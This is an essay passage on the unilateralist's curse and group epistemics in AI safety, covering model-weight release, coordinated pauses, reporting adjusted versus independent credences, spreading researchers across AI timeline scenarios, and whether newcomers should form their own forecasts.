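If each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and any one of them can act alone, the chance that someone does is 10% with one person, 65% with ten and 88% with 20. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the ten people needed a majority to act, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. But if they had all learned from the same source and shared every error, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

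The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They might discuss the evidence until they agree. If they can't talk, each can estimate the step's value assuming that everyone else judged it less favourably. In one of the paper's examples, the true value and each person's error both have a standard deviation of 1. Each person should then act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

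People can also keep their own opinions and leave the decision to a law, a custom or a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

The principle applies most clearly to publishing dangerous information and releasing the weights of a powerful AI model, since nobody can reliably take either back. If ten developers have models that could help someone build a biological weapon, one mistaken release is enough to make that help public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing a model's openness on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, which would leave less to each developer's judgement. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can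 withdraw it later, so the curse is milder. If the company is acting for profit, asking it to be humbler about the common good won't solve the problem.

Campaigning is different because one person's mistaken campaign rarely has much effect without wide support. An exception might be a violent stunt that discredits everyone who wants slower AI development.

The curse can also prevent good steps when everyone has to agree. Suppose a worthwhile pause in AI development requires five companies to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The pause has a 41% chance of failing. Under the principle, a reluctant company should join if most of the others think the pause is a good idea.

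Deciding who should get a vote is hard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the means. A vote among companies building frontier AI would leave out everyone who chose not to build it because they thought it was too dangerous.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have often done great good. Suppose each of ten people has a 30% chance of seeing that a step is good. Someone will take it 97% of the time if each is free to act alone, but a majority will approve it only 5% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, partly because people were too deferential for other reasons. A reader of the essay adds that many of the famous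 dissenters faced opponents who did not share their idea of the common good. I therefore think the principle should cover only a short list of irreversible and potentially disastrous steps, which does not include stating an unpopular probability of AI catastrophe.

### What to tell other people

One argument within AI safety is that a field suffers when everyone constantly updates on everyone else's views. People have fewer new ideas, and information cascades lock groups into shared mistakes. Beliefs also become vaguer as they spread, because the people who adopt them rarely understand the reasons as well as the person who worked them out. On this view, people should report what they think before deferring, even if that view is less accurate, because others learn more from it. Greenblatt does roughly this with his timelines.

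Lewis similarly advises people to report their "credence by my lights", meaning their independent impression, and to keep their adjusted credence mostly for private use. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions independently of the consensus but thinks a dictator should carry out the consensus policy, even if the dictator were Sumner.

Lewis wants to avoid counting some opinions twice, which happens when someone averages figures adjusted for other people's opinions with unadjusted ones. If everyone adopted the group's average before reporting, averaging their figures would change nothing. So labelling the figures as adjusted or unadjusted matters more than which kind people report.

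Reporting both figures also helps because different listeners need different ones. If a researcher's own reading of the evidence gives 12% but she would bet at 5%, a funder averaging several opinions should use the 12%, while an official with no other adviser should use the 5%. A researcher who followed Lewis's advice to keep the adjusted figure private would mislead that official.

If researchers publish two estimates, one adjusted for their peers' views and one not, a wider audience may remember only the more alarming one. When readers of Ord's essay on timelines discussed giving the public a median and two quartiles, one replied that three numbers would confuse most people. The public is probably best served by one adjusted estimate or range, with a statement that experts disagree. Among researchers, reporting both estimates is worth the extra sentence, though the unadjusted one will never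 be fully independent. Greenblatt, for example, says he can't fully separate his own view from what he has learned by talking to others.

People sometimes defer about what to do without deferring about what to believe. An engineer may follow her manager's plan because large projects need someone to make decisions. She can still say, "I'll do it your way, but the other design looks better to me." If she starts to believe in the plan just because she agreed to follow it, the organisation loses her criticism. The opposite mistake is to refuse to defer to anyone's authority. Groups that do so may end up coordinating through social pressure to share the same beliefs, which is worse for both their thinking and their coordination.

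### Hedging across a field

When researchers disagree about timelines, their field can prepare for both an early and a late arrival of advanced AI without each member preparing for both. Each scenario gets 50 person-years of work per year whether 100 researchers all split their time equally between the two or 50 specialise in each.

Specialising is more productive when people need time to keep up with a subject. Suppose that takes a fifth of the year for each scenario. People who work on both then have three fifths of the year left, so 100 of them do 30 years of new work on each scenario. If they split into two groups of 50 specialists, each group does 40 years of new work on its scenario. The advantage is larger for projects that need years of full attention, such as starting an organisation for late arrival or preparing emergency safety measures for early arrival.

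Researchers who split their time between two scenarios can achieve more than specialists when people have their best ideas early. If someone achieves 70% as much in half a year as in a full one, 100 people who split a year evenly achieve as much on each scenario as 70 specialists would. A field also needs some people who understand both scenarios, so that they can spot work useful in either and help others switch when the evidence changes.

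All 100 specialists could share the same broad distribution over timelines and still work on different projects, each choosing where another person would do the most good. The split between short and long timelines might not be even. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines is more likely to be useful if timelines turn out to be long than the reverse, which would favour putting more people on short timelines. Ord thinks people who could do valuable work that takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

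If all 100 researchers plan only for the scenario they think more likely, nobody prepares for the other, just as Kitcher's chemists all chose X-rays. Funders and career advisers can help prevent this because they see what many people are working on. Even without coordination, if each researcher chose by tossing a coin, each scenario would usually get between 40 and 60 people.

### Should newcomers have their own timelines?

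In the 2026 debate over whether newcomers should form their own timelines, one newcomer described a similar idea, half as a joke. You would assign a forecaster to each side of a die, roll it, and plan your career around the chosen forecaster's timeline. This would spread people across scenarios, but it wouldn't teach them why the forecasters disagree or when to change their plans. The newcomer eventually decided that the idea was a way of avoiding the subject and rejected it.

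The argument for deferring is that someone new to AI is unlikely to forecast better than people who have worked on the question for years. But superforecasters, company leaders and the average machine learning professor give very different answers, so she needs some judgement of her own to choose whom to defer to. She can also use existing forecasts in forming her own view, and hardly anyone recommends ignoring them all and building a model from nothing.

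Suppose it takes 200 hours to study the main forecasts properly. 100 newcomers would then spend 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. If each independently has a 1% chance of finding a serious error in a forecast that many people use, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%. Another 100 newcomers would raise this to 87%, so the second group adds much less. To find errors, the field therefore needs only some of its newcomers to study the forecasts this closely.

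Researchers who work through the arguments themselves also benefit individually. Someone who knows why a forecaster expects AI to automate research by a certain date can tell which new results should change that date, while someone who only copied the date has to wait for the forecaster to update. Working through the arguments is also practice at judging evidence, which researchers need to do when choosing projects. These benefits are largest for people who will set research priorities or advise governments. An engineer improving security at an AI company may do the same work whether advanced AI is three or 15 years away, and can reasonably adopt someone else's timeline.

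Most newcomers could start with much less than 200 hours of work. They could take one published forecast, find the assumption that most affects its date, and spend a few days checking the evidence for it. Kokotajlo did something similar with Cotra's spreadsheet. A newcomer who does this may still plan around the forecaster's date, but she will know what would make her abandon it.
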